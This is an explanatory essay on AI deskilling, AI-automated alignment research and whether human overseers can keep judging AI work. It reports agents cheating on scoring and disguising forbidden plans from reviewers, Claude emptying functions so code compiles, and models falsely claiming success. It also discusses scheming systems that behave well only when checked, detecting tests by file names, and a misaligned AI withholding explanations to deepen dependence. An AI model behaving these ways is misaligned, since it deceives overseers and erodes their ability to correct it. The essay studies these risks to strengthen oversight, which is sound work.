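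Budzyń and colleagues did not randomly assign doctors or patients to the two periods. The patients examined without software after its introduction may have differed from the earlier ones, the season had changed, and detection may have been falling anyway. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a drop, but they could not adjust for everything. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may have become less watchful without losing any skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth might search less actively without it for a few weeks, then recover.

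The review found no other direct evidence of deskilling in clinical reasoning. The Polish figures are best read alongside *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a Norwegian trial planned in advance to look for the same effect in doctors with different levels of experience. Its slightly different measure is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The trial's introduction also mentions recent studies in ordinary practice that cast doubt on how much the software helps.

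### Skills never formed, lost or no longer needed

People often use "deskilling" both for forgetting how to find errors and for never having learned. These are different situations, and neither matters much if nobody needs the skill any more.

The evidence that skills may never form is the strongest, because it includes randomized trials in which people who had AI while learning later did worse without it. The effect depends a good deal on whether people get answers or explanations, and in some trials learners who had AI did better. The effects over years are less clear. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a real shift in practice style between cohorts of learners, consistent with AI-assisted practice, but its tests don't establish that AI caused it.

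The evidence that people lose existing skills by relying on AI is weak. The Polish study is a reason to investigate further, and a software company could do so quite cheaply. It could plant faults in some code and ask experienced developers to find them without AI, once before they adopt it and again a year later. A comparison group that hadn't adopted AI would help rule out other causes.

Some skills are becoming unnecessary. Few programmers can write the machine code that a processor runs, and this does little harm because compilers produce it reliably. Translating half a million lines of code from Zig to Rust by hand may soon seem as unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing out of their quiz partly because a programmer can easily fix a syntax error with an AI query or a web search.

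It is harder to argue that people no longer need to find faults in AI-written code. A specialist can check a compiler's output against published rules, but when Claude was asked for code that would compile, it removed the errors by emptying functions that Bun needed. The steady quality figures at He's company suggest that people may not need to read every routine change, but someone still has to recognize when an AI system has met a request in the wrong way.

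Sumner could do that partly because he had spent a year writing Bun by hand. A new developer at a company where AI writes nine out of ten changes will probably have to learn the program by reading it and asking questions about it. The trials with the best learners suggest that this can work for a small library or a school topic. But those trials lasted only hours or weeks, which is too short to show whether someone can learn half a million lines of code this way.

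## Alignment research carried out by AI

People can usually test AI-written software by running it, and restore the old version if it fails. Alignment research done by AI produces methods for correcting or judging AI systems, so people who accept a faulty result may then trust a system they should have kept under control. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other models. The version on Anthropic's research blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which leaves out the restriction to well-characterized failures.

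### Ten failures and a score

Chen and colleagues chose ten failures for which researchers already had benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test questions.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in a document it is processing |
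| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it otherwise treats as false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing what the user wants |
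| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours, training a small open model that still had plenty of room to improve. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write a short paper describing a training method, and train the model with it for about 30 minutes. A separate program scored the trained model. The agents knew which benchmarks counted but couldn't see the test questions, and they weren't allowed to train the model on answers from Claude or any larger model.

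The score for one benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before).

Chen and colleagues measured how far each method closed the gap between a model's original behavior and behaving well on every question. If a model behaved well on 50 percent of the questions before training and on 80 percent afterwards, the method closed 60 percent of the gap. They combined the results from three to five benchmarks by taking the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A method that closed 90, 60 and 40 percent would score 60 percent. One that closed 90, 90 and 0 percent would score zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

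According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 percent (for sycophancy) and 96 percent of the gap without degrading the models' other capabilities. The paper reports, however, that scores for following instructions fell for all ten failures, and for five of them the drop was about 10 to 12 percentage points. The check for lost capabilities could miss a drop of that size, so it ruled out only a much larger loss.

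### Researchers who couldn't try their ideas

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on each idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

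In its summary, Anthropic illustrates this with deception, reporting that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers 20 percent. But these figures compare the agents' best methods with the average human idea. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20 percent better than the best human proposal. That would mean the best human idea closed between 62 and 71 percent of the gap, depending on which run Anthropic is describing and whether it means 20 percent or 20 percentage points.

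The researchers also had to submit descriptions of their ideas and could not revise them after seeing results. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. An idea scores zero if even one benchmark shows no improvement, and a researcher who had seen that result could have changed something and tried again, as the agents did about 150 times. Some of the agents' lead is also luck, because the highest of 150 noisy measurements is usually too high. Chen and colleagues decline to treat the result as a direct comparison for these reasons.

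They also ran the agents 30 times with one of the human ideas as a starting point and 30 times without one. The human ideas made no difference to the final scores. This may mean that such guidance isn't needed, but in all 60 runs the agents had first read the published literature, which people wrote.

### Explaining the winning methods

Before training anything, each agent had to write a short paper explaining why it expected its method to work, so that people could follow what it had tried. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether people could. The winning method against deception is not especially hard to explain, though, and one of the human researchers had arrived at the same basic idea.

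The model was Gemma-2-2B. It answers "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but it may answer differently if the user offers a $200 tip for the answer they want to hear, or asks it to continue a document that gives the capital as Sydney. Both the agents' method and the human one record the model's answer to the plain question, then train it to give the same answer under pressure. The model already has the right answer, so the training only has to stop the pressure from changing it.

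A model that practised only on false documents might learn to contradict every document. The human researcher guarded against this by mixing in examples where the pressure favoured the true answer. The agents' method uses pairs of examples that differ only in whether the planted statement is true or false. The model has to correct "Sydney" as Australia's capital and carry on normally after "Canberra", and it can get both right only by responding to whether the statement is true.

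Someone who understands how the method works can see where it won't help. For example, it won't correct a model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia, because it trains the model toward its own answer.

The explanation is less certain. The agent wrote it before it had any results, and the AI monitors that approved the paper checked only that the method obeyed the rules and that the code matched the description. The method also includes practice in following formatting instructions and a limit on which parts of the network the training may change, and either might matter more than the pairs. The agents also sometimes had a motive to mislead. A later check found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from its reviewer. None of the 39 became a method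 that Chen and colleagues report as a winner.

For sycophancy, the researchers tested what made the agents' methods work by restricting the techniques they could use. When the agents could use only ordinary training on example answers, with any examples they liked, their best method closed 4.5 percent of the gap. Adding self-distillation raised this to 18.7 percent, and with no restrictions the agents reached 26.4 percent. In ordinary training, a model learns to reproduce the words of a good answer. In self-distillation, it learns to match the probabilities that a frozen copy of itself gives to every possible next word, for instance when the copy sees the same question without the user's opinion. The best unrestricted method first made the copy less sycophantic by adjusting its internal activations. The researchers ran each condition only once, but the comparison is better evidence for an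 explanation of how the method works than anything in the agents' own papers.

The methods were also easy to follow because they were familiar. Of the proposals against sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a 2023 paper. Chen and colleagues repeated the search for two of the failures, accepting only proposals that another AI system judged surprising. The winning proposal from this search was much safer on power seeking in a separate audit but worse on sycophancy. If agents find that unfamiliar methods work more often, readers will recognize less of the research.

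### What carried over to other models

The improvement remained when Chen and colleagues applied the winning methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For all ten failures, the agents' top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

They then used Petri, a tool in which one AI system invents scenarios and talks to the model to try to provoke the bad behaviour, and another grades the worst thing the model does from 1 (safe) to 10. On deception, the untrained Gemma scored 7.5, and the winning method lowered this to about 5.7. The method had closed 82 percent of the gap on the benchmarks but only about 28 percent of the distance to 1 in the audit, though the two scales measure different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. But a method from the middle of the agents' ranking did just as well in the audit, so the agents' progress from there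 to the top had no visible effect on how the model behaved in new conversations. The score for prompt injection fell much further, from 8.7 to 2.1, although there too a mid-ranked method reached 2.5.

The results depended heavily on which measurements people chose. In one test, the agents worked against a single prompt-injection benchmark, and their best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and widened it by 12 percent on the other.

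In another run, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. One version scored 48, compared with 22 for the eventual winner, but it also refused harmless requests far more often. The researchers had expected this, because a model that refuses more looks safer on almost any test. Their check for excessive refusals rejected the version, which would otherwise have looked like the better result.

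Chen and colleagues also tried having one model align a stronger one, which is closer to what AI companies might eventually want. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, it found a set of some 2,400 training examples that closed 65 percent of the gap, compared with 72 percent for the version of Opus that Anthropic released. Sonnet had spent those hours trying to score well on the same audit, so its result may compare less well on other tests.

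### Two questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a research question, whereas Chen's agents always had a number to raise. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made them public. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the main question from each paper, six days, $3,000 for its running costs and further money for experiments. It had to write its own paper, which one of the original paper's authors then reviewed as if for the conference.

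One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The agent's paper got 2 out of 6, a rejection. The other was about building a detector for models that make predictions from tables, to warn when new data no longer resemble the data a model has relied on. That paper got 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents did the engineering well. They rented processors, repaired crashed machines, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature thoroughly enough to impress the authors. People had to patch one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they extended the deadline and asked for a more readable draft. In a survey beforehand, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

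The failures were in judgement. The agent working on the detector tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, after small tests with mostly artificial data. Although it had about 110 hours left, it then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, since six failures don't show that a seventh attempt would fail. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours.

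Both agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts later identified. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and neither started over. David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, found it "dense and heavily hedged", often to the point of hiding what the agent had done. The agents weren't trying to fool anyone. They gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and the main agent noticed all five times that subagents misreported results.

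Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. Each reviewer had also answered the same question himself and might have preferred his own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though that agent did find real data to work with. They planned further tests with newer models, including Claude Opus 5.

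Nguyen and Africa had little trouble seeing what was wrong with the papers, but they had spent months on the same questions. Ordinary reviewers have much less background. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them. A laboratory that gives a question to an agent because none of its staff has time to work on it will usually have to judge the result with as little background as an ordinary reviewer.

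### Judging the research or the researcher

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it, though most real evaluation mixes the two. People can evaluate the output by reading the argument, repeating the experiment or asking other AI systems to help them find faults. They can evaluate the process by studying how the system behaves on problems whose answers they know, what goes on inside it, and whether its good behaviour will extend to problems they can't check.

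If an agent has correctly predicted the results of 190 out of 200 experiments, researchers have good reason to believe its prediction about the next one, even if they can't follow its reasoning. That reason is weaker if the next question is of a different kind. It disappears if the agent is scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims) and answers honestly only where it expects somebody to check. Carlsmith thinks that getting good alignment research out of a scheming system would probably require strong ways of evaluating the output itself.

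How well people can do that depends on the kind of research. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, people mainly check whether a measurement improved, as in Chen's experiment. In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. People are fairly good at this, and much alignment research is normal science. In conceptual research, no experiment or formal proof can settle a question, so people have to rely on thinking about it. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where people have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

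Researchers can tell that a training method is bad when the score doesn't improve. It is harder to detect a bad argument that good behaviour in tests predicts good behaviour in a far more powerful system, and a researcher who makes one may convince most of their colleagues and never learn that it is flawed. Carlsmith is still fairly hopeful, because he expects agents that are good at empirical work to help people test ways of evaluating work that isn't empirical.

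Jan Leike of Anthropic is a leading advocate of using AI to do alignment research. In 2022 he proposed that people should first build an AI system that does this research at least as well as the best human experts, then use its work to align stronger systems. He has argued that this is feasible partly because judging research is easier than producing it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, which he co-wrote with Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to train a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. The agents did better than human researchers, and the team concluded that automating this kind of research "is already practical".

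Critics mostly accept such results and question how far they extend. *Automation collapse* argues that if people validate AI-made alignment research by testing it, they will still have to establish safety themselves, much as they would for methods written by people. Another objection is that a company can learn from its sales that it failed to make a model more capable and try again, but may not get a second chance if it wrongly believes a model is aligned. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute make the most detailed case, starting from Leike's own distinction between crisp tasks, where people can verify success, and fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree.

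### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan in which each generation of AI agents studies the next, and people use the results to estimate how likely the next generation is to be safe. The paper assumes that the agents are not scheming. People can easily supervise some fuzzy tasks, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a large one. They expect AI to make mistakes on these tasks that are harder to catch than human mistakes.

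Training is one reason reviewers can miss mistakes in AI-written research. Suppose an AI system writes 100 reports, 20 of which contain a mistake, and reviewers notice 15 of the mistakes. Its developers then train it to write reports that reviewers approve. If this works perfectly, the 15 noticeable mistakes disappear, but the other five remain because reviewers approved those reports as if they were correct. The reports are better than before, but reviewers now find no mistakes and may conclude that none are left.

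AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as scheming_test.py. If the model being tested can see the file name, it can detect the test and behave well. A reviewer checking the test's design may not think to check the file name. Models can also recognize who wrote a text from subtle clues, so an agent's writing style could reveal the test without any reader noticing.

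Other arguments may be impossible for human reviewers to evaluate. An agent might claim that a model is safe because a certain pattern never appears in its activations, and defend the claim with a concept it formed from millions of examples. Reviewers could confirm that the pattern never appears but be unable to judge whether its absence is evidence of safety.

Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so ten copies checking an experiment may well all miss a flaw that one of ten people might notice. Chen's experiment ran this risk because versions of Claude proposed the methods, approved the code, looked for cheating and graded the audits. Agents also produce far more work than people do, and hurried reviewers catch less. At the software company, reviewers left more changes unread when output tripled.

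These arguments are mostly predictions, and today's mistakes are often easy to find. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 percent of cases. The original authors in Kirgis's study also easily found the faults in the agents' papers. But the faults people notice are the ones developers can train away, so finding many now is little reassurance about later systems.

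### Ten sound papers and one bad conclusion

A safety judgement can be badly wrong even if every paper behind it is sound. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its next model is scheming. AI agents then write ten papers, each of which would justify halving the odds on its own. If the papers are independent, the odds fall to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 percent.

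Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one theory of how models work, for example that a model's behaviour is that of a character it has learned to play. If the theory is false, the papers reveal nothing, and the probability stays at 50 percent. If the company still thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the theory is false, the probability of scheming is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%.

This is about fifty times as high as the first estimate, although none of the ten papers contains a mistake. A reviewer who carefully checked each paper on its own would not have caught the problem, because it lies in the relation between the papers. A real case would involve hundreds of papers, with many shared assumptions that nobody had listed. Reading only the most important papers would help, but if an agent chose them, people would be relying on its judgement about which ones matter.

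Science often survives errors of this kind because later experiments expose them. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and a better theory contradicted it. Their mistake put nobody in danger. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on later experiments in this way, since the decisive one would be to release the system. They conclude that agents have to do the fuzzy work well the first time, and cite Leike himself, who reviewed and discussed their paper, for the observation that researchers have made little progress on training agents to do so.

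### Testing the reviewers

Researchers could measure how often people miss such mistakes. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a proposal to give AI safety researchers flawed research from an AI system, or a flawed model, without telling them about the flaws, and see whether they notice. If they miss fairly simple flaws, they have no reason to expect they would catch subtle ones, even from a system that isn't trying to hide anything.

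The author now thinks the design mostly doesn't work in its original form "for various reasons", but doesn't list them. Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Ziegler, two safety researchers who heard a short version, liked the question more than this way of answering it. One difficulty is that the organizers can plant only flaws they have thought of, while Bowkis and colleagues worry about flaws that don't occur to people. Another is that participants who guess they are being tested will read more suspiciously than they would on an ordinary working day.

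In the closest existing test, Marks and colleagues tampered with a model and asked several teams to find out what was wrong with it. This tested how well the teams could investigate a model, not how well they could judge research. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with AI help, looks for them. They also suggest using problems that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, so that somebody knows the right answer.

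Kirgis's study has already produced some suitable material. The agents made mistakes without anyone planting them, and the original authors have recorded them. Kirgis and colleagues have invited other experts to judge the agents' work. If safety researchers who had never worked on these questions reviewed the papers before reading the original authors' verdicts, comparing their reviews with those verdicts would show how much an ordinary competent reader misses.

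## Whether overseers become better judges or more dependent

Even if reviewers caught every flaw in AI-made research, they would still have to decide what to do with the sound results. The safety team at an AI company might receive a hundred such results in a year from a system it doesn't fully trust. By the end of the year, the team may know much more about how AI systems go wrong, or it may just have a hundred useful tools that only the same system can repair.

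### What overseers keep when the AI is replaced

People who understand a result keep what they have learned when a company replaces the AI that produced it. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiment made a small model less deceptive by training it to stick to its own answer under pressure. Anyone who understands why this works has learned the theory that some models can produce the right answer but abandon it under pressure. They could test the next model by asking it a question plainly, asking again with a bribe, and comparing the answers. With enough such pairs, a team could build an instrument that measures how much pressure a model withstands.

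The team doesn't need Claude for any of this. The theory may not hold for the next model, but the team knows what it predicts and can check. Go players can likewise check a repaired program, now that they know to test it with a ring of stones. Heidari and Mohseni say the practical reason to want understanding is that it lets a community foresee, diagnose and correct failures, including those of the systems it relies on.

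The gain in overseers' judgment doesn't depend on the AI's motives. If a misaligned system correctly explains why another model deceives people, the explanation is as useful as it would be from a trustworthy system. The misaligned system might leave out failures it shares with the other model, so overseers can't assume its explanation is complete, but they can check each claim in it.

### A tool that nobody can explain

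Overseers can learn how reliable a tool is even if nobody can explain how it works. Suppose an AI system writes a program that detects sabotaged code. The overseers plant 200 faults in code the AI has never seen, and the program finds 180. They then run it on 1,000 clean files, and it flags 20. They now know that it catches about 90% of faults like the ones they planted and raises few false alarms, so they can use it on the next system. The test is independent of the AI because the overseers chose the faults and know the right answers.

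But they have learned only about faults like the ones they planted. Chen and colleagues give a similar warning about their own training methods. They looked only at failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and checked for lost abilities only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and following instructions. They also didn't test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. Somebody who knows why a method works can make a reasonable guess about that instead of having to measure again after every change, as somebody with only the score must.

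The British navy used lemon juice against scurvy for decades without learning how to judge a replacement. It began issuing the juice to sailors in 1795, and scurvy nearly disappeared from its ships, although nobody knew about vitamin C. In the 1860s the navy switched to West Indian limes, whose juice contains much less of the vitamin. Hardly anyone noticed the difference, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop. When polar explorers later developed scurvy, some doctors concluded that tainted meat caused it.

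### How dependence builds up

Dependence can begin when people use one unexplained result to produce the next. Suppose the team uses its detector to clean the training data for a new model, then has that model write a better detector. If the first detector misses one kind of sabotage, examples of it stay in the data, and the new model may learn to treat them as normal. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same problem once agents design their own measures of alignment, because a flaw in a measure will spread to all the research that tries to improve it. *The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) describes how a flawed result can enter the training data of later models and shape the hypotheses and experiments they propose.

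People could still catch such errors by checking, but AI makes checking a larger share of the time a project takes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) points out that research can go only as fast as its slowest stage. Suppose a project takes a hundred hours, ten of them spent on checking. Halving the checking saves 5 percent of the time, and few managers would risk a mistake for that. If AI does the other ninety hours of work in one hour, the project takes eleven hours, and halving the checking saves 45 percent. Anthropic has reported that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person.

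Companies have already handed much of the checking to AI. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, an automated Claude reviewer reads all proposed code changes at Anthropic. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, write that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week. AI filters and summarizes the flagged transcripts, and people then read about 50. Only one or two transcripts in a thousand are flagged, so people read roughly one in every one to two million. These figures are inferences from what Anthropic has chosen to publish.

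Reading only a tiny share of transcripts isn't alarming in itself, because people need a filter to find rare dangerous ones. If one transcript in a million were dangerous, people reading 50 random transcripts a week would take almost 400 years on average to find one. But the monitors flagged the 50 that people do read, so reading them can reveal false alarms and not misses. To estimate the misses, people would have to plant bad transcripts and count how many the monitors catch.

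*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote that his colleagues increasingly depend on the models "even to perceive the world" and that he barely looks at raw code any more. It also quotes another OpenAI researcher, known as roon, who recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are the impressions of a few people, but they support the paper's view that the volume of AI work will overwhelm overseers long before its difficulty does. The paper also notes that when Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task, a person must approve the output but needn't understand it.

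Eventually overseers may be unable to tell a sound system from one that only looks sound. Passing a test is good evidence only if an unsound system would probably have failed. Suppose a system has a 50 percent chance of being sound, and that sound systems pass 95 percent of the time and unsound ones 90 percent. A pass then raises the chance that it is sound to only 51 percent. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests have recently failed to distinguish companies' working models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Asking a similar AI system for a second opinion may not help. Jeannot calls that kind of replication an echo, because the two systems share blind spots.

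People still set the broad research directions and decide which models to release, but Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to start delegating these decisions soon. OpenAI has warned that people could become "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand".

### Why an AI might keep its reasons to itself

A misaligned AI could have a reason to make people more dependent on it. People who have only its results must come back for more, but once they can explain those results, they can manage without it and may use what they have learned to find its faults. It might therefore supply results without explanations, or explanations that win people's approval without helping them predict anything.

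A motive to withhold explanations isn't evidence that a system does so, though. A system with no hidden aims may also leave out an explanation because nobody asked for one or because no short one exists. It may also write persuasive but empty explanations if its developers rewarded it for pleasing readers. Whether a system gives an explanation, and how good that explanation is, are therefore only weak evidence about whether the system is aligned.

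Overseers can test explanations without knowing the motive behind them. They could plant faults in some of a set of results, then give the whole set to two groups of readers, with explanations for only one group. If the explanations inform, the group that has them will accept more of the sound results and fewer of the faulty ones. If they only persuade, that group will accept more of both.

### Findings that outrun their readers

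How well people keep up with AI's findings also affects whether they become dependent on it. Suppose AI produces 100 findings in the first year and doubles its output each year, while people come to understand 50 findings a year and forget none. They understand 50 of 100 findings after one year, 100 of 300 after two, 150 of 700 after three and 200 of 1,500 after four. The table shows the share of all findings to date that people understand, first under these assumptions and then under others.

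| How much people digest | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 findings every year | 50% | 33% | 21% | 13% |
| 100 findings every year | 100% | 67% | 43% | 27% |
| 50 explanations every year, each covering ten findings | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| 50 findings at first, doubling every year | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50 findings at first, tripling every year | 50% | 67% | 93% | 100% |

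Employing twice as many readers delays the decline by little more than a year. Explanations that cover ten findings each delay it by about four years, but the share still falls to 13 percent in year eight. To stop the decline, people have to speed up as fast as the AI does, or the AI has to slow down. If it produced only 100 findings every year, the share would stay at 50 percent.

AI could help people work faster by reducing how much they have to read. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a body of research into a few new papers. The agent's score would depend on how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from those papers. But a person who reads them won't necessarily be able to explain the conclusions, even if an agent can predict them.

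The first row of the table is too pessimistic if only some findings matter. Heidari and Mohseni propose that people start with findings whose failure would do serious harm or be hard to reverse, and with those that many others rely on. If one finding in twenty is like this, there will be 5 in the first year and 40 in the fourth, and people can understand them all. They fall behind only in the fifth year, when 80 arrive. However, the row also overestimates how much people retain. If they lose a tenth of what they understand each year, through retirement or lack of practice, then learning 50 new findings a year will never bring the total above 500.

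Some decisions, such as judging a model safe to release, rest on several findings at once. Suppose a decision rests on ten, and that people's chance of understanding each one is independent of the others. If they understand 90 percent of findings, they will understand all ten in 0.9¹⁰ of cases, or about 35 percent. If they understand half, they will understand all ten in 0.5¹⁰ of cases, or about 0.1 percent. So even a community that understands most of its findings may seldom understand everything behind an important decision.

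This result depends on how many findings the argument needs. If the decision needed only three, people would understand all of them in 73 percent of cases at the higher rate and 12.5 percent at the lower. If any three of the ten were enough, even people who understood half of all findings would understand at least three in about 95 percent of cases. Overseers can also look up the ten findings and study them, which would take about ten weeks at 50 findings a year, however little they understood of everything else.

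The ten findings are also unlikely to be independent. If they all use the same technique, people who understand it may understand all ten, so the chance of that could be closer to 50 percent than to 0.1 percent. But a shared technique also makes the findings weaker evidence, because one false assumption could undermine them all.

### Depending on experts is normal

Heidari and Mohseni argue that trusting an AI differs from the trust in other people's understanding that science has always relied on. When a scientist relies on a colleague, somebody in the community understands the matter, and others can question that person and hold them responsible. If an AI produces a result that no person understands, there is nobody to question. They are answering the objection that trusting AI is nothing new, and they cite the philosopher Ortmann, who argues that people need only establish that an AI system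 is reliable.

An overseer who doesn't understand an AI system's research can ask the system to explain it, and it may do so more patiently than a colleague would. But Heidari and Mohseni point out that current AI systems have no reputation to lose and that a scientific community can't sanction them as it can its members. An overseer who can judge a system only with that system's help also has no second opinion. Depending on human experts is fairly safe because there are other experts to consult, as when a hospital that suspects a surgeon of malpractice asks another surgeon to investigate.

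A related objection is that scientists lose understanding all the time. Few physicists can derive all the results their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do their statistical software's calculations by hand. Heidari and Mohseni accept this but argue that when individuals stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to other people, such as toolmakers, specialists and teachers. AI can take over a task without anyone keeping that understanding. Another difference is that earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can do the whole job, including the criticism that would expose its mistakes.

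This reply is convincing about AI but slightly overstates how well people in the past understood what they relied on. No toolmaker or specialist in the navy understood how lemon juice prevented scurvy, and sailors suffered as a result. Dependence has long been common, but it hasn't always been safe. Still, the objection offers a reasonable standard. Overseers don't have to understand everything themselves, as long as someone does and can judge the AI's work without relying on the AI.

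### Who establishes that a method is safe

*Automation collapse* considers who does this work when AI invents the methods for making AI safe. In its most cautious arrangement, people design the overall method and AI fills in details, such as what each part of a network does. In a bolder one, AI invents the method, and people judge it by testing the models it produces. People can also read the method and check the reasoning behind it.

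The post's main claim is that testing without reading saves people less work than it seems to. Suppose an AI system invents a training method, and the models trained with it pass every test. People could study the method until they understood why it produces safe models, but then they would be reading the AI's work. Otherwise they need a good reason to think that the tests would have exposed an unsafe model, given what the AI was able to do. That reason amounts to a safety argument for a procedure that people designed, with AI filling in the details. The bolder arrangement is then the same as the cautious one and needs the same scrutiny.

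Adding that the AI had little opportunity to exploit the tests doesn't help, because people then have to explain why the opportunity was small enough. They also have to rule out known problems, such as that a long piece of work can be unsafe even if every step looks safe, and that people can make the same mistake however often someone rewords the question.

Reading the AI's work avoids the collapse but has its own difficulties. Suppose an AI system tries to show that a model is misaligned by producing an innocent-looking request to which the model responds badly. The AI may have tried thousands of rewordings before one happened to get past the model's safeguards. Someone who saw only the final request might think the model had bad intentions, when it was merely easy to trick. To judge the evidence fairly, they would need to know how the AI found the request.

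According to the post, automation could make progress much faster. The post doesn't advise against it, but recommends looking for a less automated version of the same plan, which people could analyse and secure more easily and which might need only a weaker, less dangerous model. The argument is also compatible with using tools that people can't explain. A navy that knew nothing about vitamins could have kept testing each new juice on long voyages. Overseers who test a method they can't explain still have to understand the test, and they can reuse a good test on the next system. But they can't learn why the test would catch a failure just by running another test, because the same question would arise about the second test.

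### What alignment researchers expect

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) makes perhaps the strongest case that people can keep up. His plan is still to build a trustworthy AI researcher as good as human researchers and have it work out how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. He argues that people will be able to read and understand its work because "it's our domain of expertise after all". He reasons that if people could have worked out how to align a superintelligence, an AI researcher at their level can too.

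Leike concedes that many current methods won't work the same way once people no longer understand what models do. He compares this to "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust", or raising a score without knowing what is behind it. His team spent a good part of 2025 on hard tasks without clear right answers and made little progress. He expects AI researchers to make up for poor judgement by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

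The weak point in Leike's case is that people may not read what they are able to read. He reports that Claude was already doing most of his team's transcript reading. A commenter on the post also objected that even routine research involves constant judgement. An agent that writes code for an experiment decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't separate out the tasks that need judgement and check only those.

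Bowkis and colleagues make the strongest form of the opposing case, arguing that automated research could "survive extensive human checks" and still be catastrophically wrong about whether the next model is safe. They say reading more carefully may not be enough, because the remaining mistakes are ones that careful readers miss.

The two sides are partly discussing different stages. Leike's case depends on people being able to judge the first human-level AI researcher, while Bowkis and colleagues also consider every later generation. Both could be right if people judge the first one well but then become unable to judge its successors. *Agenda reflection testing automated alignment*, a post that cites Leike's optimism as one reason for its timing, warns that early successes may leave little margin for error if things suddenly fail. Carlsmith sees many ways for the plan to fail but still thinks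 people should try very hard to make it work.

### What overseers could do without the AI

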